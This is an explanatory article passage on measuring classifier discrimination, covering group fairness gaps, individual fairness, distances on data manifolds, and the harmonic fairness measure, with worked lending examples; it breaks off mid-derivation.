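# Measuring model discrimination with distances on data manifolds

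## What are disparate treatment, group statistics and data manifolds?

Algorithmic fairness is the study of whether computer models that make or support decisions about people discriminate against some of them. Lenders, employers, hospitals and courts use such models. Most assessments compare groups, for instance the share of women and the share of men whom a model approves for a loan. A smaller number treat each person's record as a point in space, measure the distances between points, and check whether people whose points are close together receive similar predictions. Some of these methods also assume that the points lie on or near a manifold, a curved surface that takes up only a small part of the space around it.

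The models are mostly classifiers, which are functions that take a record and return one of a fixed set of labels. In lending, the record might hold an applicant's income, debts, years in the current job and postcode, and the labels might be "will repay" and "will default". Developers fit the classifier to past records with known outcomes. Many classifiers first compute a probability, such as 0.7 for repayment, and then apply a cutoff to choose the label.

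A sensitive attribute is a characteristic such as race, sex or age on which someone wants to assess discrimination. Deleting it from the records gives limited protection, because other columns often carry the same information. Such a column is called a proxy, and it can reveal the attribute even if nobody recognises it as one. In a segregated city, for example, postcode is a proxy for race. *Fairness Through Awareness* (Dwork, Hardt and colleagues, 2011) uses the term "redundant encoding" and notes that months or years of online activity can reveal a person's group even after the field that states it is deleted. It cites an informal study of Facebook that used the sexual preferences of a man's male friends to predict whether he was interested in men.

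Disparate treatment means treating a person differently because of a sensitive attribute. For example, a lender might quote a woman a higher interest rate than a man with the same finances because she is a woman. Disparate impact occurs when a rule that is neutral on its face has worse outcomes for one group. If a lender refuses every mortgage below $100,000, and Black applicants more often want cheaper houses, the rule turns them away more often.

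Proxies make disparate treatment hard to separate from disparate impact, since a lender can choose a neutral-looking criterion precisely because it tracks race. The distinction now matters a good deal in American lending. In April the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal regulator, issued a final rule, *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), under which the country's main credit discrimination statute does not cover disparate impact. Neutral criteria remain unlawful under the rule only where they serve as proxies that someone designed or applied with the intention of favouring or harming a group. In October two organisations sued over the change, according to *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026), an announcement from the law centre that helps to represent them.

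### Three ways to compare groups

A group-statistic audit compares rates between groups. Three such comparisons recur throughout the literature. Let *a* stand for the sensitive attribute, with *a* = 1 for the privileged group and *a* = 0 for the other. Let *y* = 1 mean that the applicant would repay, let *ŷ* = 1 mean that the model approves the loan, and let P stand for a proportion. Bian and Luo (2024), in *Measuring Model-Induced Discrimination via Efficient Fairness Approximation*, who use these statistics as baselines for a distance-based measure of their own, define each as an absolute difference:

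Demographic parity gap = |P(*ŷ* = 1 given *a* = 1) − P(*ŷ* = 1 given *a* = 0)|

Equal opportunity gap = |P(*ŷ* = 1 given *a* = 1 and *y* = 1) − P(*ŷ* = 1 given *a* = 0 and *y* = 1)|

Predictive parity gap = |P(*y* = 1 given *a* = 1 and *ŷ* = 1) − P(*y* = 1 given *a* = 0 and *ŷ* = 1)|

The demographic parity gap compares approval rates between groups. The equal opportunity gap compares them only among people who would repay. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (2016) introduced the condition behind this second gap with lending in mind. The condition requires that people who would repay a loan have an equal chance of getting one, but it doesn't restrict how the lender treats people who would default. The predictive parity gap compares repayment rates among approved applicants.

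Suppose a lender receives 100 applications from each group.

| | Group 1 | Group 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 100 | 100 |
| Would repay | 60 | 40 |
| Approved | 50 | 30 |
| Approved and would repay | 45 | 24 |

The approval rates are 50% and 30%, so the demographic parity gap is 20 percentage points. Among those who would repay, the model approves 45 of 60 in group 1 (75%) and 24 of 40 in group 0 (60%), an equal opportunity gap of 15 points. Among those it approves, 45 of 50 repay in group 1 (90%) and 24 of 30 in group 0 (80%), a predictive parity gap of 10 points. (The second row is a luxury of invented examples. A real lender never finds out whether the people it refused would have repaid.)

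Suppose the lender closes the first gap by approving 20 more people from group 0. If it chooses them with some care, perhaps 12 of the 20 will repay. The demographic parity gap falls to zero. The equal opportunity gap is still 15 points, but it is now in the opposite direction (90% against 75%), which the absolute value hides. The predictive parity gap grows to 18 points. Closing one gap has widened another, and this is a general problem because the three conditions behind the gaps conflict except in special cases.

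The lender could also fill the 20 places in alphabetical order of surname. Only 16 of the 70 people it had refused in group 0 would have repaid, so an arbitrary choice of 20 should include about 5 of them. The demographic parity gap is again zero. The equal opportunity gap is 2.5 points, much smaller than under the careful choice, but the predictive parity gap rises to 32 points. Alphabetical selection therefore does at least as well as the careful choice on two of the three statistics, even though it could refuse an applicant named Young with a sound credit history and lend to one named Adams with a worse history.

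### Individual fairness

That applicant's complaint is about a comparison between two people, and averages over groups cannot register it. Dwork and colleagues made the same objection to demographic parity, giving examples in which parity holds while the outcome is "blatantly unfair" to an individual. Their alternative, individual fairness, is the requirement that similar people receive similar predictions, given a stated measure of similarity. In symbols, for every pair of people *x* and *x′*,

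D(M(*x*), M(*x′*)) ≤ d(*x*, *x′*).

Here M(*x*) is the set of probabilities that the classifier assigns to the possible outcomes for person *x*, D measures how far apart two such sets of probabilities are, and d measures how far apart the two people are. For a yes-or-no decision, with the most common choice of D, this reduces to something simpler. If *h*(*x*) is the predicted probability of a yes, then

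|*h*(*x*) − *h*(*x′*)| ≤ d(*x*, *x′*),

the form that Rothblum and Yona (2018), in *Probably Approximately Metric-Fair Learning*, take as their starting point. The difference between two people's predictions may not exceed the distance between the people. If a model gives one applicant a probability of 0.70 and another 0.55, the difference is 0.15. The pair passes if the applicants are 0.2 apart and fails if they are 0.05 apart.

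The rule forbids very different predictions for people who are close, but permits identical predictions for people who are far apart. A model that gives everybody the same probability therefore satisfies the rule under any distance, which is why Dwork and colleagues look for the most useful model among those that do.

Hard cutoffs make the rule harder to satisfy. A model may give two applicants nearly equal probabilities, such as 0.501 and 0.499, but a cutoff at 0.5 approves one and refuses the other. If the rule applies to those final decisions, the outcomes differ by 1, the largest possible difference, so the applicants would have to be at least that far apart to justify it. Dwork and colleagues avoid this by letting the classifier randomise, so that near-identical applicants have near-identical chances of approval.

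The inequality does not include the sensitive attribute, so race or sex can matter only through the distance d. Suppose a model gives probabilities of 0.70 and 0.55 to two applicants with the same finances and different postcodes. If the distance counts postcode as a relevant difference and puts the applicants 0.3 apart, the model satisfies the inequality. If the distance ignores postcode, they are 0 apart and the same model violates the inequality, because any difference in their probabilities is then a violation.

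The choice of distance can also build in a ban on using a sensitive attribute. In a hiring example from Yeom and Fredrikson (2020), in *Individual Fairness Revisited*, the distance between two applicants who differ only in race is zero. A model that satisfies individual fairness under that distance must give both the same answer, so it cannot be using race directly. (It could still be using a proxy, unless the distance deals with proxies too.)

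Yeom and Fredrikson also prove that any model, even a flagrantly racist one, is individually fair under some distance. If the distance between two people is defined as the difference between the model's own predictions for them, the two sides of the inequality are equal and the model passes. Calling a model individually fair is therefore uninformative unless the distance is named and defended.

The definition needs a fair metric, a distance meant to count only the differences relevant to the decision. Dwork and colleagues acknowledged that justifying one is among the hardest parts of their scheme. They imagined a public metric, open to dispute and revision, which a regulator might impose or a civil rights organisation might propose. They noted that rough metrics such as credit scores are already in use, though they conceded that a credit score looks more like a measure of quality than of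 similarity. They thought existing machine learning techniques could help to build distances between members of the same group, but that human insight and knowledge of the field might be necessary for comparisons across groups, on which a finding of discrimination rests.

### Surfaces in the data

An analyst who has no fair metric can use geometric distance instead. A record with three numerical features is a point in three-dimensional space, a record with 99 is a point in 99-dimensional space, and the straight-line distance between two records can be calculated the same way in both. But the number of dimensions depends partly on how the data is encoded. Income, one of the datasets in Bian and Luo's experiments, describes 30,162 people by 14 features, which become 99 when the analyst recodes them as yes-or-no columns. A dataset on criminal reoffending goes from 11 features to 402. Recoding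 adds no information about the people, but it places them in a far larger space, and they occupy very little of it.

A manifold can describe the region that the data occupy. It is a space, possibly curved, that looks flat at small scale. The surface of the Earth is an example. A street map can treat a town as flat because the curvature shows up only over longer distances.

A data manifold can be pictured as a sheet of paper rolled loosely into a scroll. It takes three numbers to locate a point in a room, but only two to locate a point on the paper, the distance along the sheet and the height up it. Rolling the sheet does not change this. The intrinsic dimension of a manifold is the number of coordinates needed to locate a point on it, so the scroll has intrinsic dimension two even though it sits in three-dimensional space.

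We can estimate intrinsic dimension from the points alone. If points are scattered evenly over the paper, doubling a small radius around one of them roughly quadruples the number of neighbours within it, as on any flat surface. In a solid block, the number would grow eightfold. Each extra dimension doubles the growth factor, so we can infer the dimension from the growth rate, at least while the radius is too small to reach the next layer of the scroll.

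The manifold hypothesis is that real data with many features tend to lie on or near a manifold of much lower dimension. The reasoning is that features constrain one another. For example, an applicant's salary, tax bill, rent and credit limit rise and fall together, so most arbitrary combinations of the four describe no plausible person. If a few underlying circumstances largely determine most of the features, the records should lie near a surface with only a few dimensions. The hypothesis is harder to justify for loan records, which contain categories and gaps, than for smoothly varying data such as photographs.

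If it does hold, straight-line distance can mislead. Suppose neighbouring layers of the scroll are one centimetre apart, at about five centimetres from the centre. Two points facing each other across the gap are one centimetre apart through the air, but the route between them along the paper goes once round the scroll, roughly 31 centimetres. If the paper represents the people who could exist, the straight line between those points passes through people who could not. For example, in a table of yes-or-no columns, the point halfway between a married homeowner and a single tenant has a value of one half for both marriage and home ownership, which no real person can have. Whether two applicants count as similar may therefore depend on whether distance is measured along the manifold or in a straight line.

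Suppose the points on the sheet are coloured red and blue by group. Bian and Luo apply the principle of individual fairness to this picture, proposing that the manifold of the unprivileged group should lie as close as possible to that of the privileged group. If the reds sit at one end of the sheet and the blues at the other, different predictions for the two groups might reflect real differences in their records, or the history that put them at opposite ends. We can't tell which from the geometry alone. But if reds and blues are scattered over the same part of the sheet, each red point has a blue neighbour with almost the same finances. If a model then approves the blues and refuses the reds, the small differences in their records do little to justify the decisions, so the difference in treatment needs explaining.

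## How is distance measured on a data manifold?

To find out whether each red point has a blue neighbour, an analyst has to measure distance along the sheet, but has only a finite list of records and not the sheet itself. Analysts usually estimate distances between pairs of people, either from the records or from a model trained on them, and then combine many of these into one distance between groups.

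### Ambient and geodesic distance

Ambient distance is the straight-line distance between two points in the full feature space. It equals the square root of the sum of the squared differences on each feature. Two applicants who differ by 0.3 on income and 0.4 on debt, and on nothing else, are 0.5 apart. The distance depends heavily on the features' units. If income is in dollars and job tenure is in years, tenure has almost no effect on the distance, so analysts usually rescale the features first. Every distance below depends on how the features are rescaled.

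Geodesic distance is the length of the shortest path between two points that stays on the manifold. It is never less than the ambient distance. Arias-Castro and Le Gouic (2017) point out in *Unconstrained and Curvature-Constrained Shortest-Path Distances and their Approximation* that the two agree for every pair of points only when the set is convex, meaning that the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it. A rectangular sheet of paper is convex when flat but not when rolled up.

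For nearby points, straight-line distance is almost the same as distance along the manifold. On a circle of radius 1, two points separated by an arc of 0.5 are 0.495 apart in a straight line, an error of about 1%. Two points on opposite sides are 3.14 apart along the arc and 2 apart in a straight line, an error of 36%. Arias-Castro and Le Gouic, building on earlier work, give a general bound. If no shortest path on the manifold bends more sharply than a circle of radius R, two points at geodesic distance *a* (up to πR) are at least *a* − *a*³/(24R²) apart in a straight line. Halving *a* cuts the largest possible shortfall to an eighth. Straight-line distance is therefore a good approximation over short distances, and the standard method for estimating long distances along the manifold relies on this.

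### Estimating geodesic distance with a graph

The method comes from Isomap, an algorithm that Tenenbaum, de Silva and Langford published in *A Global Geometric Framework for Nonlinear Dimensionality Reduction* (2000). It replaces the unknown surface with a graph, which is a network of short links.

1. Measure the ambient distance between every pair of records.
2. Link each record to its *k* nearest neighbours, or to every record within a fixed radius.
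3. Give each link a length equal to the ambient distance between its ends.
4. For any two records, find the route through the links with the smallest total length. That total is the estimate of their geodesic distance.

Isomap then uses the estimated distances to draw a flat map of the data. A fairness assessment doesn't need the map, but it offers a way to check the distances. One test used 698 synthetic images of a face, each a list of 4,096 pixel values, in which only the left-right pose, the up-down pose and the direction of the light varied. With *k* = 6, Isomap produced a map with three coordinates, which correlated with the three causes of variation at 0.99, 0.90 and 0.92, so the distances had evidently captured the right structure. The same check isn't possible for loan applicants, because nobody knows the true causes of variation among them.

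Five equally spaced points on a half circle of radius 1 show how the estimate works. Label them A to E, with A and E at the ends. The true geodesic distance from A to E is the length of the arc, π or about 3.14, and the ambient distance is 2. Neighbouring points are 0.765 apart in a straight line. If we link every pair less than 1 apart, only neighbours qualify, and the route from A to E has four links with a total length of 3.06, which is 97% of the true distance. With nine points, again linking only neighbours, the total rises to 3.12.

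The result depends on which links we allow.

| Rule for linking points | Shortest route from A to E | Length |
|---|---|---|
| Every pair less than 1 apart | A–B–C–D–E | 3.06 |
| 2 nearest neighbours | A–C–E | 2.83 |
| 3 nearest neighbours | A–B–E | 2.61 |
| 4 nearest neighbours | A–E | 2.00 |

A has neighbours on only one side, so even with *k* = 2 its second neighbour lies past B, and the route cuts a corner. At *k* = 4 every point is linked to every other, so the graph distance equals the ambient distance.

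A single wrong link can do the same damage. The best graph in the table gives a length of 3.06. Adding one link straight across the gap from A to E creates a shorter route and drops the estimate to 2. On the scroll, a wrong link across the 1-centimetre gap between layers also shortens the estimated distances between other points. The link's ends are 31 centimetres apart along the paper. Two points between them, each 5 centimetres from a different end, are 21 centimetres apart along the paper, but the route through the link is only 11 centimetres.

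*Recovering Manifold Structure Using Ollivier-Ricci Curvature* (Saidi, Hickok and Blumberg, 2024) calls such links shortcut edges and proposes a way to remove them. Noise in the records can create a shortcut by putting a point in the gap between two layers. Shortcuts are not always longer than good links, so deleting the longest links does not reliably remove them. The method instead compares the neighbours of a link's two ends. Many of these neighbours are shared or linked to each other if the link is good, whereas the two sets lie far apart in the graph if it is a shortcut. The algorithm sets the suspicious links aside, finds the shortest route between each pair of ends without them, and deletes a link only if that route is long. The method improved several kinds of geometric analysis on real and artificial data, though the supporting proofs concern the limit as noise shrinks towards zero.

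### When the estimate converges

Tenenbaum and colleagues proved that Isomap's graph distances approach the true geodesic distances as the number of records grows. For any margin of error and any probability below 1, there is a number of records beyond which every pair's estimate falls within the margin with at least that probability. The theorem has three main conditions.

- The links must be short compared with the tightest bend in the manifold.
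- They must also be shorter than the manifold's branch separation, which is roughly the width of the narrowest gap between two parts of it that are far apart along the surface. On the scroll this is about a centimetre.
- The records must be dense enough that each link-sized patch of the manifold contains plenty of them.

These conditions conflict. Let *r* be the maximum length of a link, and let *g* be the largest distance from any point on the manifold to its nearest record. Arias-Castro and Le Gouic show that the graph distance can exceed the true distance by a fraction of at most 4*g*/*r*, provided *g* is no more than a quarter of *r*, because the route has to zigzag between records. Links also cut corners, which makes the graph distance too short, and this error grows with the square of *r*. For a manifold that bends no more sharply than a circle of radius 1, with *r* = 0.3 and *g* =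 0.01, the true distance can exceed the graph distance by at most 1.8%, and the graph distance can exceed the true distance by at most 13%. Shortening the links to 0.1 reduces the first figure to 0.2% but raises the second to 40%. Typical errors should be smaller than these bounds. Both errors vanish only if *r* shrinks and *g* shrinks faster.

Halving the gaps requires roughly four times as many records on a surface of intrinsic dimension two, and about a thousand times as many in ten dimensions. The Isomap paper warns that the necessary sample may be "impractically large" for manifolds that are sharply curved, tightly folded or unevenly sampled. An analyst who has only the records also cannot confirm that the conditions hold, because they depend on the bends and gaps of the true manifold.

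Two practical details affect which people end up close together. One is the third step, which gives links their lengths. *Shortest path distance in random k-nearest neighbor graphs* (2012) proves that if an analyst instead counts the *k*-nearest-neighbour links in a route, the count converges to a misleading distance, because links are longer where records are sparse. If one region of a two-dimensional surface is 16 times as crowded as another, its links are about a quarter as long, so crossing the same distance takes about four times as many. Two applicants with unusual finances would then seem closer together than two applicants with common finances, even if the true distances were equal.

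If no chain of links connects a person to the main body of records, that person's graph distance to everyone there is infinite. Tenenbaum and co-authors recommend excluding such records from further analysis. That is harmless in a study of handwriting, but in a fairness assessment it excludes people because their records are unusual, and they may have the best grounds for complaint.

### Measuring length inside a model

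The graph method needs only the records. We can instead train a model to represent the manifold and measure distances on the surface it learns. An autoencoder is one such model. Its encoder compresses a record into a short list of numbers, and its decoder turns such a list back into a record. The space of these lists is called the latent space. As the numbers vary, the decoder's output traces out a surface in the space of records, which serves as an estimate of the data manifold.

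*Latent Space Oddity* (Arvanitidis, Hansen and Hauberg, 2017) measures the distance between two people's latent lists by how much the decoded record changes along a path from one list to the other, rather than by the straight-line distance. Straight-line distance has no natural units, and training can stretch some regions of the latent space and squeeze others.

Suppose the latent list *z* has *d* numbers and the decoder *f* returns a record with D features. The decoder's Jacobian, J, is a table with D rows and *d* columns whose entries give the rate at which each feature changes as each latent number changes. A small latent step Δ*z* changes the decoded record by approximately JΔ*z*. The squared length of that change is

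(JΔ*z*)ᵀ(JΔ*z*) = Δ*z*ᵀ(JᵀJ)Δ*z*,

where ᵀ means swapping a table's rows and columns. The matrix in the middle,

G = JᵀJ,

is the pullback metric. It converts a small step in the latent space into a length in data space, and because J varies from place to place, so does the conversion. For a path *z*(*t*) that starts at *t* = 0 and ends at *t* = 1, adding up the small steps gives

length = ∫₀¹ √( *z*′(*t*)ᵀ G(*z*(*t*)) *z*′(*t*) ) d*t*.

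The geodesic distance between two latent points is the length of the shortest path between them, measured on the manifold. A path's length can be approximated by decoding closely spaced points along it and adding up the ambient distances between successive outputs. Finding the shortest path requires an iterative search, so computing a geodesic distance takes far more computation than computing a straight-line distance.

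The half circle shows what G does. Let *z* run from 0 to 1, and let the decoder *f* return the point (cos π*z*, sin π*z*). G equals π² everywhere, so every latent step becomes π times as long in data space, and the distance between the ends is π, the true length of the arc. A second decoder, *h*, returns (cos π*z*², sin π*z*²). Its outputs form the same half circle, but G is now 4π²*z*², so equal latent steps cover more distance in data space as *z* increases. The straight-line latent distance from the end at *z* = 0 to the top of the half circle is 0.5 under *f* and 0.71 under *h*, but the pullback distance is 1.57 under both.

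*Identifying metric structures of deep latent variable models* (Syrota, Zainchkovskyy and colleagues, 2025) proves that this holds generally. If two models describe the same distribution of data on the same surface, they agree on geodesic distances, provided that neither decoder maps two latent points to the same record. They need not agree on straight-line latent distances, and requiring this restricts the decoder to flat surfaces. The researchers also trained 30 models from different random starting points and measured the distances between the same 100 pairs of test images in each. The pullback distances varied less between models than the straight-line ones did, both for handwritten digits and for photographs of faces, although the face model's decoder was not guaranteed to map different latent points to different images. This matters when assessing individuals, because whether two applicants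 count as similar should not depend on the random starting point of training.

Older evidence also suggests that pullback distances are more meaningful. Arvanitidis and colleagues clustered latent representations of handwritten digits, using three sets of three digits. The accuracy scores were 78, 78 and 65 out of 100 with straight-line distances, and 94, 90 and 81 with pullback distances. However, *The Riemannian Geometry of Deep Generative Models* (2017) found that surfaces learned from two collections of photographs had "surprisingly little curvature", so straight latent lines ran close to the geodesics. The face experiment by Syrota and colleagues may help reconcile these findings, because straight and geodesic routes decoded to very similar sequences of images but the distances still differed. At least for photographs, measuring length in data space may matter more than following a curved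 route.

A shortest path may also cross parts of the latent space that held no training data, where the decoder's output is unreliable. *Latent Space Oddity* therefore adds a second term to G, based on the decoder's estimate of its own uncertainty. This term makes paths longer where uncertainty rises, so the shortest ones tend to follow the data. Standard networks estimated this uncertainty badly away from the data, sometimes high and sometimes low, so the paper instead uses a network whose uncertainty necessarily grows with distance from the training examples.

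Even with a perfect decoder, we still have to choose how to compare two records. JᵀJ gives equal weight to a one-unit change in any feature. The general formula is G = JᵀMJ, where M sets the weight of each feature and combination of features. *Counterfactual Explanations on Robust Perceptual Geodesics* (2026) notes that the pullback metric inherits any flaws in M. If M gives postcode a large weight, two applicants from different districts will also be far apart in the latent space. Syrota and colleagues accept that they have partly replaced one hard problem with another, but argue that most data come with units of measurement, which make M easier to choose. Their argument is more persuasive for physical measurements than for a table that mixes dollars, years and marital status. Researchers have nevertheless begun to use the pullback metric in fairness work. For example, *Causal Manifold Fairness*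 (Rathore, 2026) requires G to stay the same when a person's sensitive attribute changes.

### From pairs of people to groups

Assessing discrimination often requires a single distance between two groups, as in the harmonic fairness measure. Three definitions of this distance are common. Each can use either the ambient or the geodesic distance d(*a*, *b*) between an individual *a* in group A and an individual *b* in group B.

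To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose the manifold is a curve, so that one number gives each person's position and the geodesic distance between two people is the difference between their numbers. The reds are at 0, 1, 2 and 3, and the blues are at 0.5, 1.5, 2.5 and 3.5.

The Hausdorff distance is the largest distance from any point in either group to its nearest point in the other:

H(A, B) = max( max over *a* of min over *b* of d(*a*, *b*), max over *b* of min over *a* of d(*a*, *b*) ).

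Every red point is 0.5 from the nearest blue point, and every blue point is 0.5 from the nearest red point, so the Hausdorff distance is 0.5. The formula includes both directions because they can give different distances.

The average nearest-neighbour distance uses the same nearest-neighbour distances but takes their mean over everyone in both groups:

N(A, B) = (sum over *a* of min over *b* of d(*a*, *b*) + sum over *b* of min over *a* of d(*a*, *b*)) / (number of people in A and B).

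All eight distances are 0.5, so this is 0.5 too.

The Wasserstein distance is the least average cost of moving one distribution onto another. Picture each group as an equal amount of earth, divided evenly among its members. A transport plan states how much earth, π(*a*, *b*), to move from each *a* to each *b*, such that every *a* gives up its whole share and every *b* receives exactly its share. Then

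W(A, B) = the minimum, over all such plans, of the sum of π(*a*, *b*) × d(*a*, *b*).

Here the best plan moves each red to the blue just above it, an average distance of 0.5. The groups can differ in size because a plan can split one person's share among several people. Kwegyir-Aggrey, Santorella and Brown (2021), in *Everything is Relative*, favour this distance for comparing groups' outcomes partly because the best plan can also be used to match individuals across groups.

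If the last blue moves from 3.5 to 13.5, its nearest red is 10.5 away, so the distance from blues to reds rises to 10.5. The distance from reds to blues stays at 0.5, because every red still has a blue that close. The Hausdorff distance is the larger of the two, 10.5. The average nearest-neighbour distance becomes (7 × 0.5 + 10.5)/8 = 1.75. The Wasserstein distance becomes (3 × 0.5 + 10.5)/4 = 3, because one person's share of the earth has to move to the outlier. The final column of the table shows the results for 1,000 people in each group, at the same spacing, when again only the last blue moves.

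| Distance between groups | 4 per group, no outlier | 4 per group, one outlier | 1,000 per group, one outlier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hausdorff | 0.5 | 10.5 | 10.5 |
| Average nearest-neighbour | 0.5 | 1.75 | 0.505 |
| Wasserstein | 0.5 | 3 | 0.51 |

The Hausdorff distance depends entirely on one applicant, however large the groups are. If somebody typed an extra zero into that applicant's income, the result comes from the typing error. If the record is correct, the applicant has no counterpart in the other group, which an average over 2,000 people almost completely hides. Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues use a more sensitive variant of the Wasserstein distance, which squares each distance before averaging and takes the square root at the end. In the example with four people per group, this variant gives about 5.3 instead of 0.5.

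The Wasserstein distance differs from the other two when three reds and one blue are at position 0, and one red and three blues are at position 3. Everyone shares a position with a member of the other group, so the Hausdorff and average nearest-neighbour distances are both zero. The Wasserstein distance is 1.5, because half of the earth has to move 3 units. If position 0 stands for secure finances and position 3 for precarious ones, most reds are secure and most blues are not, and only the Wasserstein distance reflects this imbalance. Whether the imbalance should count depends on the question. A large imbalance shows that the groups differ in their circumstances, but the two nearest-neighbour measures more directly address whether there are reds and blues in the same circumstances to compare.

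The choice between ambient and geodesic distance matters most when the groups are far apart. If all the reds are at one end of the five-point half circle and all the blues are at the other, each of the three group distances is 2 in a straight line and 3.06 through the graph. When the groups are thoroughly mixed, the graph links most people directly to their nearest neighbour in the other group. The length of that link is the ambient distance, so for those people the ambient and geodesic distances to that neighbour are equal.

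## How does the harmonic fairness measure score a classifier?

The harmonic fairness measure (HFM) applies the Hausdorff distance twice to the same people. One calculation uses the outcomes on record, the other uses the model's predictions, and the score compares the two distances. Bian and Luo (2024), in *Does Machine Bring in Extra Bias in Learning?*, introduced the measure, and the revised paper, accepted in June 2026 under a new title, keeps the same definition. They wanted a single number that would reflect both individual and group fairness, on the reasoning that it starts from distances between individuals and ends with a distance between groups. ("Harmonic" seems to refer to this aim. The formula contains no harmonic mean.)

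### The definition

The calculation has five steps.

1. Split the records into two groups by the sensitive attribute. Call the privileged group S₁ and the other S₀.
2. Delete the sensitive attribute from every record. If the data contain several, such as race and sex, delete them all. Proxies such as postcode stay in.
3. Add each person's recorded label to the record as one more column, and find the Hausdorff distance between the two groups. Call it D.
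4. Replace the labels with the model's predictions and find the distance again. Call it D_f.
5. Divide the second distance by the first and subtract 1.

In symbols, the score is

df = D_f/D − 1.

The distance between two people is the straight-line distance over their features and labels together. If their features are *e* apart and labels are 0 or 1, this distance is *e* when their labels match and √(*e*² + 1) when their labels differ.

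Bian and Luo take D to reflect bias in the data and D_f to reflect bias in the algorithm. On their reading, a score of zero means the classifier adds no bias beyond what the data already contain. A positive score means it adds some, and a negative score means it "somehow reduces" the bias in the data. But D is a rough gauge of bias, because it also grows with any ordinary difference between the groups' features.

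If D is zero, the formula divides by zero, so Bian and Luo define the score as 0 if D_f is also zero and +∞ if D_f is positive. D is zero only when everyone has an exact counterpart in the other group, with the same features and the same label. If D_f is then positive, at least two people with identical features received different predictions. A model without randomness can only do that by using a sensitive attribute, so an infinite score is strong evidence of disparate treatment. Infinite scores should be rare, since few real datasets contain an exact counterpart for everyone.

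A dataset with D = 0 can still be biased, although Bian and Luo call it "perfectly unbiased", because the Hausdorff distance does not depend on how many people share a position. Suppose that 90 of the 100 people in group 1 have good finances and repay, and the other 10 have poor finances and default. In group 0, 10 people have good finances and repay, and 90 have poor finances and default. Everyone has an exact counterpart in the other group, so D is zero. A model that predicts every outcome correctly has a demographic parity gap of 80 percentage points and a score of 0.

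### A worked example

Four people apply for loans. The only feature is a credit score, rescaled to between 0 and 1. A label of 1 means the person repaid, and a prediction of 1 means the model predicted that they would.

| Person | Group | Credit score | Label | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |
| Q | 0 | 0.6 | 1 | 0 |
| R | 1 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |
| T | 1 | 0.7 | 1 | 1 |

The model is right about everyone except Q.

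With the labels, P and R are in the same place, and Q and T are 0.1 apart. Everybody is within 0.1 of someone in the other group, so D = 0.1.

With the predictions, Q and T are √(0.1² + 1²) ≈ 1.005 apart. Q now has a closer neighbour in R, 0.4 away, because the model refuses them both. T has no closer alternative, since P, the only other member of group 0, is √(0.5² + 1²) ≈ 1.118 away. The largest nearest-neighbour distance is therefore T's, so D_f ≈ 1.005 and

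df ≈ 1.005/0.1 − 1 ≈ 9.05.

The measure correctly identifies Q and T as a pair the model treated differently even though they have similar credit scores and both repaid. But its score doesn't show that group membership affected the predictions. A lender who approved everyone with a credit score above 0.65, without knowing anybody's group, would make the same four predictions.

The score also doesn't show which group the model treated worse. Suppose the model approves Q and refuses T instead. Q's nearest counterpart is now T, again 1.005 away, so D_f and the score don't change. A lender who saw a score of 9.05 would have to check the records to find out whether the model had wronged someone in group 0 or group 1.

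### Several groups and several attributes

The original measure handles one sensitive attribute with two values. *Approximating Discrimination Within Models When Faced With Several Non-Binary Sensitive Attributes* (Bian, Luo and Xu, 2024) extends it to attributes with more than two values, such as race, and to several attributes at once.

For each person *i*, let *mᵢ* be the distance to the nearest person outside *i*'s own group, using features and labels. The extended measure combines these distances in two ways:

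D_max = the largest *mᵢ*,

D_avg = the mean of the *mᵢ* over all *n* people.

With only two groups, D_max is the original D, and D_avg is the average nearest-neighbour distance from the previous section. For several attributes, the analyst repeats the calculation for each one, then takes the largest of the maximum distances and the mean of the average distances. Doing the same with predictions in place of labels gives D_f,max and D_f,avg. The scores are

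maximum HFM = log(D_f,max / D_max),

average HFM = log(D_f,avg / D_avg).

The logarithm keeps the score's sign but weights proportional increases and decreases equally. If the predictions double the distance, the original score is 1, and if they halve it, the score is −0.5. With natural logarithms, the scores are 0.69 and −0.69. The published figures fit base-ten logarithms, which give scores 0.43 times as large. The examples here use natural logarithms unless stated otherwise.

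For the four loan applicants, the nearest distances are 0, 0.1, 0 and 0.1 with labels, and 0, 0.4, 0 and 1.005 with predictions. The maximum version therefore gives ln(1.005/0.1) ≈ 2.31, and the average version gives ln(1.405/0.2) ≈ 1.95.

With three or more groups, the extension can miss discrimination because a person's nearest counterpart can come from any other group. Suppose everyone in groups A, B and C has identical finances, and the model refuses all of A, approves all of B and approves half of C. Everyone in A has a refused counterpart in C, and everyone in B has an approved counterpart there. Every nearest distance is zero, so both D_f,max and D_f,avg are zero even though the model treats A and B in opposite ways. The original version, with B as the privileged group and A and C merged into the other, gives a distance of 1.

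Taking the largest distance over several attributes can also hide a change in one of them. Suppose the distance by race is 2 with both labels and predictions, while the distance by sex rises from 1 with labels to 1.41 with predictions. The largest distance is 2 in both cases, so the overall score is 0. Anyone using the maximum version would do better to look at each attribute separately, as Bian and colleagues do in their experiments.

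### How one person can decide the score

Bian and Luo warn that the score is "highly sensitive" to the people used in the calculation. A small addition to the loan example shows how much one person can change the score.

We now add four yes-or-no features to the records, with a value of 0 for all four applicants, so the distances between them don't change. We also add a fifth applicant, U, who belongs to group 1 and has a credit score of 0.2 and a value of 1 on all four new features. U defaulted, as the model predicted.

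The nearest member of group 0 to U is P. They differ by 1 on four features, so they are √4 = 2 apart, with labels and with predictions alike. Everyone else's nearest distance is at most 0.1 with labels and 1.005 with predictions. U therefore determines both Hausdorff distances:

D = D_f = 2, and df = 0.

The score has fallen from 9.05 to 0. Under Bian and Luo's interpretation, the classifier now adds no bias, although it still refuses Q and approves T. No one else's record, label or prediction has changed.

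The average version still detects the difference. The five nearest distances add up to 2.2 with labels and 3.405 with predictions, so the score is ln(3.405/2.2) ≈ 0.44, or 0.19 in base ten. That is well below the 1.95 it gave before U was added, but clearly positive. Bian and colleagues describe the average distance as more resilient to noise, and that resilience helps here even if U's record is correct.

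The example is an extreme case of a general limit. Let *h* be a person's distance to the nearest member of the other group, measured on features alone. When labels are added, that member is still *h* away if the two labels agree and √(*h*² + 1) away if they differ. Another member may now be nearest, but adding labels cannot shorten any distance, so no one in the other group is closer than *h*. The person's nearest distance with labels therefore lies between *h* and √(*h*² + 1).

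Now let H be the Hausdorff distance on features alone, which is the largest *h* over everybody in both groups. Taking the largest value on each side gives

H ≤ D ≤ √(H² + 1).

The same argument applies to predictions, so D_f lies in the same range. The ratio is smallest when D_f is at the bottom of the range and D at the top, and largest in the opposite case. For H above zero,

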